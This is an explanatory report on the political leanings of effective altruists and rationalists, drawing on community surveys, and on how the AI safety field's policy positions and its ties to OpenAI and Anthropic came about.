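# The politics of effective altruists and rationalists, and AI safety's positions on policy

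## Effective altruists, rationalists and the AI safety field

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement, begun in Oxford around 2009, whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. The rationalists are the community around the website LessWrong and the blog Astral Codex Ten. They try to reason better, and they took an interest in the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) long before most computer scientists did. The two communities supplied many of the early researchers, advocates and funders of AI safety, the field concerned with preventing catastrophes from advanced AI.

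Most effective altruists and rationalists are left of centre. A minority are libertarians, who want the state to interfere as little as possible with personal and economic choices, and very few are conservatives. Since about 2023, the AI safety field has taken positions on issues that divide American politicians, including federal regulation, state law and limits on selling chips to China. Critics often attribute these positions to their holders' politics. This explanation is hard to check because the same people also have similar beliefs about the danger of AI, depend on a small number of funders and live in a few cities.

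### Where the field's people came from

The worry about AI began with a few writers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 and launched LessWrong in 2009. The philosopher Nick Bostrom ran Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival. Both argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could escape human control and destroy humanity.

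Effective altruism, by contrast, began as an academic philosophy and grew into a community and then a movement, as MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) recounts. Its best-known practice was donating to charities backed by good evidence. Many effective altruists came to share the rationalists' concern through longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions now. On that view, even a small reduction in the risk of extinction can matter more than a very large number of malaria nets.

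Effective altruism only partly overlaps with the AI safety field. According to *EA Survey Cause Prioritization*, respondents to the EA Survey, which the research group Rethink Priorities runs, would on average give 29.7% of resources to global health and development, 23.2% to AI risks and 18.7% to farm animals. So many effective altruists have little to do with AI, and their politics affect the field only so far as they join it, fund it or lend it their reputation.

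The most detailed evidence on how people moved from the communities into this kind of work comes from a funder. In late 2020 Open Philanthropy, the largest funder linked to effective altruism (it renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025), surveyed about 200 people, most of them involved or interested in longtermist work. On average they had first heard of effective altruism or neighbouring ideas at the age of 20, as Rose, in *Introduction & Takeaways*, reported. When Open Philanthropy asked what had done most to increase their expected impact on the world, several influences scored well on every measure:

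- 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, and the Centre for Effective Altruism
- local and university EA groups
- Bostrom's institute
- the writings of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer

The groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone earned between 40 and 55% of the credit that respondents gave to all groups.

The sample is clearly skewed, because Open Philanthropy invited mostly people whom its staff or advisers already knew. Rose warned that the data are mainly about success stories. People who came to AI safety directly from computer science departments, or who considered the field and decided against it, would hardly appear in it. Longtermist work also includes causes other than AI safety, such as preventing pandemics. The survey therefore describes well the route into the field that its main funder was paying to expand, but it is a poor guide to how many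 people took other routes.

Funding came through the same connections. Open Philanthropy's money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Looking back on 2023, the organization said its early commitment to AI safety had helped raise awareness of the risks and bring about the first steps to address them. Funders tend to judge their own grants favorably, but few other donors were funding this work early on.

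### Why party labels fit badly

An American party label implies a set of views on taxes, business, sex, religion and guns, but people in these communities often agree with Democrats on some of these issues and Republicans on others. When the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, looked at a LessWrong survey, he found that nearly all the Republicans in it were libertarians who considered the party the lesser of two evils.

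Alexander (2017) offered a cultural label instead. His essay *I Can Tolerate Anything Except The Outgroup*, first published in 2014, divided Americans into a Red Tribe (evangelical religion, guns, country music) and a Blue Tribe (vague agnosticism, higher education, support for gay rights). It also mentioned a "partly-formed attempt to spin off a Grey Tribe", whose typical members hold libertarian views, share Richard Dawkins's style of atheism, read a lot of blogs, and get angry about the War on Drugs and the National Security Agency. Alexander thought he showed every sign of being one of them.

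People kept using the label, though it is a rough description based on Alexander's own observations, and he usually counted the Greys as part of the Blue Tribe. It mainly describes manners and taste, so it is much more useful for guessing someone's social circle than for guessing whether they want the government to license AI models.

The term "technocratic liberalism" is an attempt to describe the opinions themselves, and it fits effective altruists better than the more libertarian rationalists. Technocratic liberals care about civil liberties, like markets, accept redistribution and trust experts to design policy in small, reversible steps. They prefer a carbon tax to a ban on petrol cars, and looser zoning to rent control. Many identify as left-wing in surveys, as educated city-dwellers tend to, but agree with the trade-union left on little.

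The political scientists Bertsou and Koedam write that citizens with technocratic attitudes favour solving problems through scientific and technical expertise and reject party politics as harmful to the common good. They describe earlier evidence on where these citizens sit between left and right as "fragmented and inconclusive", so a preference for expertise is weak grounds for guessing a person's party.

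Technology entrepreneurs have a similar mix of political views. Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018) surveyed them for *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* and found them liberal on redistribution and conservative on regulation. The researchers reported in Good Authority, a political science site, that 74% of the entrepreneurs wanted labour unions to have less influence, compared with 33% of Democratic citizens. Malhotra told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that some people call this type the "liberaltarian". In the same interview, Broockman accepted that self-interest explains some of these views but argued that values also contribute.

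Founders and effective altruists are different groups, and the opinions of one shouldn't be inferred from those of the other. Views differ even within the AI safety field. AE Studio, a company that does alignment research (technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and 250 effective altruists who don't do such research. According to its *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, both groups cared little for tradition, but the researchers leaned towards liberty as a moral value and the effective altruists leaned away from it.

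### How recruits' politics could shape a field's positions

Politics most directly influences people's policy positions by affecting which policies they think of first. Someone who admires carbon taxes and expert agencies will respond to a new danger by proposing testing, technical standards and reports to a regulator, and may never consider a street protest. A libertarian will probably start with liability law and insurance. This can happen without either of them being biased about the facts. People draft the kinds of policy they already know how to draft, so a field full of people with similar politics will consider a narrow range of options.

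Politics also affects whom people know and trust. When Alexander wrote his essay, he lived in a Republican congressional district and estimated that he knew about 150 people. He was confident that none of them was a creationist, although polls found that nearly half of Americans were. He had not avoided creationists on purpose, but where he worked, what he read and where he ate had kept him apart from them.

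This matters more in a field that recruits through personal contacts. On one of the measures Rose reported, conversations and other direct dealings with particular people received about 30% of the credit for respondents' progress. When such a field needs a Republican to sponsor a bill or a pastor to speak for it, someone has to start by contacting a person they don't know.

Outsiders' impressions of members' politics can matter even if those politics don't affect what members propose. A visible association is enough for partisan coding, in which an issue comes to be seen as belonging to one party. In 2022 Carrick Flynn, whom MIT Technology Review described as effective altruism's first political candidate, lost a Democratic primary in Oregon. His main issue was preventing pandemics, which didn't inherently belong to either party, but a Republican staffer who looked up the movement afterwards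 would still have found a Democratic candidate. AE Studio counted only six self-described conservatives across its two samples and warned that the shortage could cause problems like those already seen in universities, especially as both communities took up policy advocacy.

### What else could explain the positions

The main rival explanation for people's policy positions is their threat model, meaning their account of how AI could cause a catastrophe and what could stop it. A socialist and a Reaganite could have the same one. Someone who expects an uncontrollable machine to kill everyone has reason to want AI development halted. Someone more worried about terrorists making a virus with a chatbot's help will want safeguards on particular models, and someone who fears a coup will scrutinize who controls the systems.

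Funders may also shape the field's policy positions. Advocacy groups need grants, and donors have their own priorities and, in some cases, investments in AI companies. Effective altruists surveyed by AE Studio rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than AI risk, but predicted that other members would put AI risk near the top. Actual spending was closer to the prediction than to their own ratings. AE Studio's interpretation was that large funders such as Open Philanthropy care more about AI risk than ordinary members do, and that members had mistaken the funders' priorities for the community's. If members' opinions don't determine spending, there is little reason to assume that they determine the field's policy positions.

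The party in power matters because anyone who wants a federal law or an executive order has to persuade whoever can deliver it. That meant a Democratic White House in 2023 and a Republican one from 2025. An organisation can change its language and allies between those dates without any of its staff changing their views.

The field's political contacts also depend partly on location. It is concentrated in the San Francisco Bay Area, London and Washington. Crooked Timber's *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians* (2023) says that San Francisco used to be one of the three main fundraising stops for leading Democrats, alongside New York and Los Angeles, and that before 2016 Democrats thought of technology as a "clean" industry. A safety group that opened an office there would have met Democrats whatever its own views. The article, by one of the researchers behind the survey of entrepreneurs, also conjectures,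 without survey evidence, that technology's elite was moving right on matters beyond regulation. If so, a group in the same office would meet people with different politics a few years later.

These explanations are hard to separate. The biggest funder came out of effective altruism. Many people moved to the Bay Area because they already feared what the companies there were building. And people learn their threat models partly from their friends, whom they chose partly because of politics.

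### Three questions for each case

To distinguish between the explanations, it helps to ask what position members' politics alone would predict, whether people with different politics took the same position, and whether the position changed while politics stayed constant.

The first question is a useful test only if the prediction could turn out false. "Libertarians oppose new regulators" could, but "technocratic liberals favour sensible policy" fits everything the field has ever done and so explains none of it. On the second question, agreement across political lines shows that a position does not require a particular politics, although allies may have arrived at it for different reasons and may abandon it for different reasons too. If a position changes while its holders' politics stay the same, that suggests something else changed, such as the technology, the money or the government. None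 of the three questions settles whether a position is seen as partisan, since it can owe nothing to its holders' politics and still become associated with a party.

Yudkowsky is a good test of whether people's general politics predict their views on AI law. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) counts himself among the "old-school classical Heinlein liberaltarians", after the science fiction writer Robert Heinlein, and says that as a boy he took from the humorist P. J. O'Rourke the lesson that government is violence. From that alone, one would predict hostility to almost any AI law. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who says he thinks as a classical liberal and loves as a conservative, fits this prediction by opposing "literally almost all AI regulation" in *Before Leviathan Wakes*.

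Yudkowsky wants a worldwide ban on building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He proposes a treaty under which governments would gather the specialised chips that train and run large AI systems into a limited number of internationally supervised datacentres. In his 2023 *TIME* article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he wrote that states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

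Yudkowsky thinks the way a product should be regulated depends on how far its harm spreads. If it endangers only customers who know the risk, he would by default leave the decision to them and the company. If it may kill bystanders, as cigarette smoke can, he thinks cities and countries should try different laws and people can choose where to live. If it kills people on the other side of the planet, he thinks it should be governed by treaties. He puts superintelligence in the last group because a datacentre in Iceland could end the world as surely as one in California. He also thinks partial measures would achieve very little, since stopping 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the victims.

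A libertarian can reach a similar conclusion through the law of damages. Someone who puts a neighbour's life at risk owes the neighbour compensation. If the risk is to everybody's life, the compensation has to be paid in advance, because nobody would be left to collect it afterwards. No company could afford to pay that much. Both arguments depend almost entirely on the premise about danger, and a libertarian who rejects it has no reason to accept either conclusion.

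There is decent evidence that support for restricting AI development crosses political lines. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, calls for a ban in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) on the ground that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. That argument does not depend on any opinion about taxes or the size of the state. Milder restrictions also have support across political lines. Roughly two-thirds of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's sample seemed to support pausing or slowing AI development, but only about 55% called themselves progressive. Even if every progressive was in favour, more than a tenth of the sample must have been supporters who were not progressive.

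The answer to the third question is less clear. Yudkowsky founded his institute in 2000 to speed up the arrival of advanced AI, but within a few years he came to think that such a machine could be lethal and reversed course. His libertarian leanings predate that change and outlasted it, so they cannot explain it. They did soften, though, and his fear of AI may be the reason. He now distinguishes between force that people can predict and avoid and force that they cannot, a distinction he expects fellow libertarians to roll their eyes at. He also admits that politicians have sometimes been more sensible than the angry libertarian books of his youth had led him to expect.

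## What community surveys show about political views

Libertarians make up about a quarter of respondents to LessWrong's reader census, but only about 7% of respondents to the EA Survey. Both surveys rely on volunteers. Neither community has a full list of its members, so nobody can draw a random sample or check whether respondents resemble the people who don't answer. In both surveys, most respondents are on the left and conservatives are rare. The share of conservatives differs, partly because the surveys word the question differently.

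### Effective altruists

The 2024 EA Survey had 2,078 respondents. About 70% placed themselves on the left or centre-left, 11.9% in the centre and 4.5% on the right or centre-right. Another 7.3% chose "libertarian", a separate option. Rethink Priorities suspects that people with looser ties to the movement are less likely to take part, so the results probably describe committed members best.

Two years earlier, respondents were further left. Sleegers and Moss's *EA Survey 2022*, which had 3,567 respondents, found that 76.6% of those who answered the political question were on the left and 2.9% were on the right. Counting people who didn't answer, the left's share was 63.6%. Most rounds since 2014 have included the question, and over that decade the centre-left has grown steadily. The libertarian share is lower than in the first years but has hardly changed recently.

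The left's share fell after 2022, which could be because left-wingers quit the movement or because they changed their views. One reader thought quitting was the more likely explanation, since the number of respondents had dropped by about 40% and the movement had been through several scandals. The survey team could check this by looking for the same people in both years, because just over 90% of respondents in each round had logged in or given an email address.

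| Answer in 2022 | People | Not found in the 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1,013 | 77% |
| Centre-left | 1,083 | 73% |
| Centre | 210 | 74% |
| Centre-right | 61 | 85% |
| Right | 18 | 83% |
| Libertarian | 152 | 72% |

People on the left were only slightly less likely to return to the survey than people in the centre, but many of those who did return had changed their answer. Of the 228 returning respondents who had called themselves "left" in 2022, 61 now chose "centre-left", and only one had moved to the right of centre. Of the 292 who had chosen "centre-left", 32 moved to the centre and seven to the left. Changes in people's views, or at least in the labels they chose, therefore explain the fall better than people leaving the survey does. The 2022 figure may also have been a little high by chance, because it was above the trend of the three previous results.

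The higher rates for the right are weak evidence that conservatives are leaving, because they are based on only 79 people. If those 79 had disappeared at the same rate as everyone on the left and centre-left, about 59 would have gone, eight fewer than the 67 who did. The 95% confidence interval, which shows the range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well, is about 74 to 92% for the centre-right and 61 to 94% for the right. Both ranges include the left's 77%. Some of the missing people may also have skipped a survey or used a different email address without leaving the movement.

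The right's share rose to 4.5% in 2024 mainly because there were fewer other respondents, so the increase doesn't mean that many conservatives joined. At most 94 respondents were on the right that year, compared with at least 79 in 2022.

### Readers of LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten

A volunteer runs the LessWrong census, usually in December, and advertises it mostly on the site. It asks people to pick from a list the political label that fits them best. In 2023, 558 people took part, and ten of them (2.0% of those who answered the question) called themselves conservative.

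| | 2014 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,503 | 186 | 558 | 279 |
| Liberal | 27.7% | 27.3% | 32.3% | 36.4% |
| Libertarian | 25.2% | 33.9% | 25.2% | 27.5% |
| Social democrat | 38.9% | 16.4% | 22.3% | 17.8% |

The share of social democrats fell partly because the survey's answer options changed. By 2022 the organiser had lengthened the list of political labels, so people who might once have chosen "social democrat" could choose "socialist" or "green" instead. The three groups together made up 32% in 2023 and 25% in 2024, which is still below the earlier 39% but a much less steep fall.

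The libertarian lead in 2022 is also doubtful. According to *2022 Survey Results*, the organiser mistakenly let people write in their own answers under "Other", and later suspected that this had drawn votes away from the liberals. But even if all ten people under "Other" had been liberals, the libertarians would still have led by 56 to 55. The small sample probably matters more, since with 165 answers the libertarian share has a margin of error of about seven points. Small counts from that year need particular care, because the write-up gives the number of American Republicans as two in one place and seven in another.

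In 2024 the conservative share rose to 5.0%, more than double the previous year's, but the number of conservatives rose only from ten to 13, in a sample half the size. *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) announced another census, which the organiser ran from December 2025, with an analysis planned for late January 2026.

Astral Codex Ten's reader survey is much bigger, with 5,981 respondents in 2024 (*ACX Survey Results 2024*) and 5,975 in 2025 (*ACX Survey Results 2025*). Subscribers receive the survey by email, so it reaches many people who read the blog but don't otherwise take part in the community. In 2025, only 12.7% of respondents called themselves rationalists or "Less Wrongers" outright, and another 43.6% said "sorta".

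When the 2025 respondents are sorted into American party categories, 65% are Democratic, 10% Republican, 3% independent and 22% something else. In the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, the 2024 figures were 28% Democratic, 26% Republican and 44% independent. The sorting is rough because respondents describe their affiliation with labels such as liberal, social democratic and libertarian, so a social democrat in Berlin may have been counted as a Democrat. The difference between the two surveys is large enough to hold even with a good deal of error.

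The apparent share of right-wingers can vary several-fold with the wording of the question. In the 2024 reader survey, 16.4% of the people who identified as effective altruists put themselves on the right half of a left-right scale, but only 4% chose the label "conservative". The scale runs from one to ten, so it has no midpoint and people in the exact centre have to pick a side. More than half of the 16.4% chose the point just right of centre.

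### Alignment researchers

None of those surveys reports separately on people who work on AI safety, but in 2024 AE Studio surveyed alignment researchers and effective altruists separately. It recruited nearly all respondents through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, and promised to donate $40 for each eligible response. About 55% of the roughly 125 researchers called themselves progressive to some extent, compared with about 80% of the roughly 250 effective altruists. Four researchers and two effective altruists called themselves conservative.

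Six of about 375 respondents, or 1.6%, were conservative, so more than 98% were not. The 95% confidence interval for the conservative share is about 0.7 to 3.4%, so the non-conservative share could plausibly be as low as 96.6%. Among the researchers alone, four of 125 were conservative, or 3.2%, with a wider interval of about 1.3 to 7.9%. The non-conservative share of the researchers sampled was therefore 96.8%, below 98%.

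These intervals allow only for chance and assume that every researcher was equally likely to respond, but AE Studio's respondents were readers of two websites who chose to answer. If conservatives were half as likely as others to respond, the true share across both groups would be about 3% instead of 1.6%. The researchers who did not call themselves conservative were not all left-wing. About 45% of the researchers did not call themselves progressive either, and they held a wide range of other views, some of which they wrote in themselves.

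AE Studio also measured moral values, using a questionnaire that scores people on three factors. Traditionalism covers respect for authority, loyalty and social norms. Compassion covers empathy, care for the vulnerable and fairness. Liberty covers personal freedom, resistance to excessive government control and the right to personal wealth. Both groups scored high on compassion, but the effective altruists scored significantly higher. The groups also differed significantly on liberty. This fits their political answers, since the group with fewer progressives and more concern for liberty probably contains more libertarians.

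AE Studio then tested whether a computer model could predict the researchers' opinions on AI from their personalities and values. The liberty score was the most useful predictor of their views on whether to pause or dramatically slow AI development. This is the most direct evidence in any of these surveys that political temperament is connected to a view on AI policy, but it is weak. All the scores may have been poor predictors, even if liberty was the best of them. AE Studio also ran many comparisons on a small sample and described the project as exploratory. Most of the researchers seemed to support a pause or slowdown anyway, so valuing liberty can't have led many of them to oppose one.

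### What the labels hide

A commenter on *EA Survey 2022* argued that its political question mainly measures whether someone is an educated city-dweller, because people in that milieu call themselves left or centre-left to show that they belong, whatever they think about policy. The commenter thought most of them actually believe in technocratic liberalism, which would have suited a moderate Republican like Nelson Rockefeller or a British Liberal Democrat. Someone else asked why, in that case, so many people chose "left" when "centre-left" was available. The objection is reasonable, since the two answers were almost equally popular in 2022.

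Asking about policies would help to settle the matter. A question about left and right can't show whether a person who answers "left" also favours competitive markets, free trade and building more houses, as a technocratic liberal would. The LessWrong census has come closer. In 2022 it asked for views on several issues on a scale from one to five, and *2022 Survey Results* gives the averages:

- abortion: 4.2, where five is pro-choice
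- immigration: 4.1, where five is open
- basic income: 3.7, where five is strong support
- minimum wage: 2.8, where five is higher
- taxes: 2.7, where five is higher

An American progressive would agree with the first three positions and probably also want higher taxes and a higher minimum wage. The average LessWrong respondent leaned slightly against both. These averages resemble technocratic liberalism, but they could also come from two groups with different views, since a third of that year's respondents were libertarians. If the libertarians averaged 1.5 on taxes, everyone else averaged about 3.3, which is mildly in favour of raising them.

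Distrust of government seems to extend beyond libertarians. In 2023, LessWrong respondents rated the statement "The government knows well how to balance costs and benefits" at only 2.0 out of five on average, although more than half of them were liberals or social democrats. The 2024 census asked which political identity people found hardest to empathise with. Communists came first with 22.3%, just ahead of reactionaries with 21.9%. Conservatives got 10.2%, libertarians 1.9% and social democrats 0.9%. Liberals, social democrats and libertarians on the site seem to have little trouble empathising with each other.

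Political labels also mean different things in different countries. In much of Europe a "liberal" supports free markets, and only about half of LessWrong's respondents live in the United States. One Dutch commenter on the EA Survey, who was used to choosing among more than ten parties, found it crazy that people describe the Democrats as left. LessWrong's American respondents included a larger share of social democrats and a smaller share of libertarians than its respondents overall. Rationalists who can vote in American elections are therefore probably further left than the full sample.

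### Whether rationalists have moved right

Some rationalists think their community has drifted to the right over the past decade. They see more links to right-wing writers, more distrust of government and more open support for free markets. They also say worry about falling birth rates has reopened arguments about abortion and gay rights, which the community used to treat as settled.

Sceptics reply that in its early years LessWrong was already discussing right-wing thinkers, including neoreactionaries, who reject democracy, and that the typical reader had strong libertarian sympathies ten years ago. They accept that the community spent a long time arguing against "wokeness", and think this made it look more right-wing than it was.

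The surveys show little change in what people call themselves. Libertarians made up 25.2% of LessWrong respondents in both 2014 and 2023, and the liberal share has grown. One suggested compromise is that the right-wing share rose from 15% to 20% in ten years. The recent censuses are too small to rule this out. In 2024, 258 people answered the political question, so a share of 20% has a margin of error of about five points.

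Answers to specific questions changed more. Average support for higher taxes fell from 3.14 in 2014 to 2.7 in 2022, and support for a higher minimum wage fell from 3.21 to 2.8. Chance alone is unlikely to explain drops this large, but the 2022 sample was an eighth the size of the 2014 sample and unusually libertarian. A more libertarian sample would lower both averages even if nobody had changed their mind.

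Astral Codex Ten reported that the share of readers with a favourable view of Donald Trump rose from 4.3% in 2024 to 7.4% in 2025. Each survey had nearly 6,000 respondents, so the change among those who answered is real. It came just after Trump had won an election, and more than nine in ten readers still did not have a favourable view of him.

The same survey is a good reason to distrust impressions formed by reading the community's websites. In the comments on the blog's articles about crime, people mostly demand tougher punishment, but 86% of survey respondents wanted no jail time for a first-time shoplifter, and 66% wanted a month or less even for someone caught ten times. People who write comments are a small and unusual part of an audience. Right-wing comments and links could therefore have become more common without readers' views changing much, and the evidence as a whole fits a small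 shift better than a large one.

### Why there are so few conservatives

The debate about the shortage of conservatives began before the argument about drift, and much of it took place in the comments on *EA Survey 2022*. A libertarian centre-right commenter said that if a racial group or one sex were this scarce, many people would take it as evidence of discrimination. Other commenters suggested more innocent explanations.

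Age is the simplest explanation for the left lean, since effective altruists are mostly in their twenties and thirties and young people lean left. One of the survey's authors compared American effective altruists with the youngest American adults. Among the young adults, 31% were Democrats and 17% Republicans, a ratio of about two to one. Among the effective altruists, 77% were on the left and 2.1% on the right, or about 37 to one. The comparison isn't exact, because half of the young adults were independents and many of them may lean left, but age can't plausibly account for most of the gap.

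Education doesn't explain much more. Among Americans with postgraduate degrees, 36% were liberal and 27% conservative. Graduates of elite universities may be further left, but the same author replied that a very large share of respondents hadn't attended one. The 2024 survey weakens this reply, since almost 80% of the people who named a university had attended one in the world's top 200, and about 30% one in the top 25.

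Conservatives may be underrepresented because fewer of them have heard of effective altruism. A separate survey by the same team suggested that about twice as many Democrats as Republicans had heard of it. Even on the generous assumption that this doubles the two-to-one skew among young people, the result is only four to one, and other factors would have to explain the remaining ninefold difference.

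Moral views might partly explain why few effective altruists are conservative. Several commenters thought that conservatives put their family, community and nation first, while effective altruists often send money to strangers abroad. Many conservatives are also religious, and about 80% of the survey's respondents were not. AE Studio's finding that both groups it surveyed place little value on tradition also fits this explanation.

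This explanation should apply less well to AI safety because, as one commenter observed, a catastrophe would kill a conservative's own family along with everyone else. Religious conservatives may also be more suspicious of AI and large technology companies than most people are. If so, conservatives should make up a larger share of alignment researchers than of other effective altruists. In AE Studio's samples, 3.2% of alignment researchers were conservative, compared with 0.8% of other effective altruists. But the samples included only six conservatives in total, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. Even 3.2% is very low, given that there is no obvious reason for AI safety to put conservatives off.

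The remaining explanation is that conservatives don't feel welcome. People prefer to join groups that include others like them, so a shortage of conservatives can persist after its original cause has gone, even if nobody discriminates. One commenter wondered whether conservatives feel less comfortable at the movement's parties than in its offices, which would matter because social and professional life in the movement overlap so much. Another said that the Centre for Effective Altruism had once asked for suggestions and never followed up. If the atmosphere were driving conservatives out, they should stop taking the surveys at a higher rate than others. They did in 2024, but by a margin of eight people. The figures also exclude anyone who was put off at a first meeting and never took a survey.

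One of the survey's authors suggested experiments to test whether conservatives are put off by effective altruism's ideas or by the people in it. Researchers could describe effective altruism to conservatives in several ways, or show some of them an account of a conference where everyone is liberal and others an account with a few conservatives present, and see whether their interest changed. The centre-right libertarian who had raised the question of discrimination also imagined a history in which socially conservative libertarians, fed up with ineffective government policies, had developed effective altruism. On that view, the present skew is due in large part to who happened to start the movement and whom they knew.

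### The people the surveys miss

None of these surveys has a representative sample of people who work in AI safety. The EA Survey includes many people who focus on malaria or factory farming. Most Astral Codex Ten readers work in other fields, and only 15% of LessWrong's 2024 respondents worked in or studied AI, which includes people who build AI systems. AE Studio's 2024 survey came closest, but it reached about 125 people.

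AE Studio's survey also does not separate out the group that matters most for policy, the people who draft bills, brief legislators and choose which candidates to support. Its researcher questionnaire was for people doing technical work, so any policy staff who answered belonged in the other sample, alongside charity workers and animal advocates. Their politics could be much like those of the researchers or closer to those of other people who work in Washington. Finding out would require listing the staff of the field's organisations, including policy groups, drawing a random sample and persuading most of those selected to answer. The questions would need to cover taxes, trade and regulation as well as party, and respondents would need good reason to trust that their answers would stay private. Astral Codex Ten already removes some political questions from its public data because people might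 get into trouble for answering them honestly.

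## Support for and cooperation with OpenAI and Anthropic

People who feared advanced AI helped fund and staff OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that now lead in building it. Most of them expected somebody to build it whatever they did, and they wanted the builders to share their fears. Some people in the field also argue that the community was never likely to fight the technology industry because it was made up of libertarian-leaning technology enthusiasts. Enthusiasm for technology probably played a part, but there is little evidence that libertarianism did.

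### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, spread over three years. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its work on safety and governance.

Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI, including the board seat, rather than from the money. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research and serious study of future policy problems. Open Philanthropy also hoped that its link with a leading laboratory would make safety work more respectable and improve career prospects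 for people who wanted to do it.

The announcement disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers when it picked out OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as the organisations most worth getting close to. The advisers were right that OpenAI would matter. But Open Philanthropy also had to judge whether it could influence OpenAI, and OpenAI employees who lived with Karnofsky were not the best people to advise it on that.

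The blogger Ben Hoffman thought OpenAI had got the better of the deal. By his count in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if $30 million meant little to OpenAI, its real gain was an endorsement from the field's main funder. Defenders of the grant reply that OpenAI already existed and had rich backers, so without the grant it would probably have raised money elsewhere a little sooner. That may be true, but it supports Hoffman's point about the endorsement, because it suggests OpenAI had little need for the money.

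### Anthropic's founders and first investors

Karnofsky was still one of OpenAI's few directors in early 2018, when it announced that Elon Musk was leaving the board. At the beginning of 2021, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's former vice-president of research, and Daniela Amodei, its former vice-president of safety and policy, founded Anthropic. At least nine other OpenAI employees joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela Amodei, left OpenAI's board the same year.

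Anthropic called itself a safety and research company, and its first money came largely from people who already worried about AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a longtime donor to AI safety, led the first round of $124 million (Anthropic, 2021). Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, and Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, also took part. Sam Bankman-Fried, then the best-known donor in effective altruism, led the second round of $580 million, when Anthropic had about 40 staff. He ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022 because he had been taking its customers' money.

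### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. The board still had this power even though OpenAI had released ChatGPT and taken billions of dollars from Microsoft. Two of the four directors who removed Altman had ties to effective altruism. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley had sat on the board of an effective altruist charity.

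More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and Toner and McCauley left the board. A law firm that reviewed the affair for OpenAI concluded that the directors had fired Altman because they had lost trust in him, not because of product safety. Many people had assumed that the directors acted out of fear about AI.

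Whatever the motive, the episode weakened the case for the 2017 grant, which was that a board seat would bring influence. The directors had the legal power to remove the chief executive, but they could not use it against the wishes of the company's staff and largest investor.

### The 2022 debate about slowing down

The fullest defence of cooperation came earlier, in Scott Alexander's essay *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* (August 2022). Alexander tried to explain to puzzled readers why people who feared AI were not fighting AI companies. He asked them to imagine oil companies and environmental activists as one "fossil fuel community" whose members all went to the same parties. He wrote that AI safety was like that, and he thought the arrangement was worth keeping.

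Alexander's main argument was that a campaign to shame AI companies would do the most harm to those capable of feeling shame, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He thought the lead in the AI race would then pass to companies such as Facebook, whose chief executive had called warnings about existential risk irresponsible, or eventually to China. He asked whether people would rather have OpenAI reach superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048, using dates he admitted were made up.

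He also thought the field had a lot to lose. The companies paid for good safety teams and gave them access to the latest models. Most AI researchers were neutral or friendly towards safety work, and a campaign against their profession might make them as hostile to its advocates as Texas oilmen are to environmentalists. The companies might also agree to voluntary limits. One team was already asking them to adopt a common policy on publishing dangerous results, and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had said he might slow down when superintelligence was close.

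Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI at the research group AI Impacts, replied that December in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). She complained of a double standard among people in the field, who had spent 15 years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence but thought it naive to try to persuade enough people not to build a dangerous one. She wrote that countries slow down valuable technologies all the time, and gave nuclear power, human cloning and many kinds of medical research as examples.

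She also questioned whether AI was a race at all, using a simple game. Two players each decide whether to build, which costs one unit. If only one builds, that player takes ten units from the other. Grace then changed the game so that any building destroys everything, costing both players ten units, either always or half the time. One player's payoffs are:

| | Ordinary arms race | Building always ends in disaster | Building ends in disaster half the time |
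|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only this player builds | +9 | −11 | −1 |
| Only the rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −11 | −6 |

Whatever the rival does, building is better in an ordinary arms race, and holding back is better if disaster is certain. If the chance of disaster is 50%, the best choice is to match the rival, so two players who can talk to each other and check on each other have good reason to stop. With these payoffs, it makes sense to build regardless of the rival only if the chance of disaster is below 45%, and to hold back regardless only if it is above 90%. Grace stressed that she had invented the numbers and that the real ones would give different thresholds.

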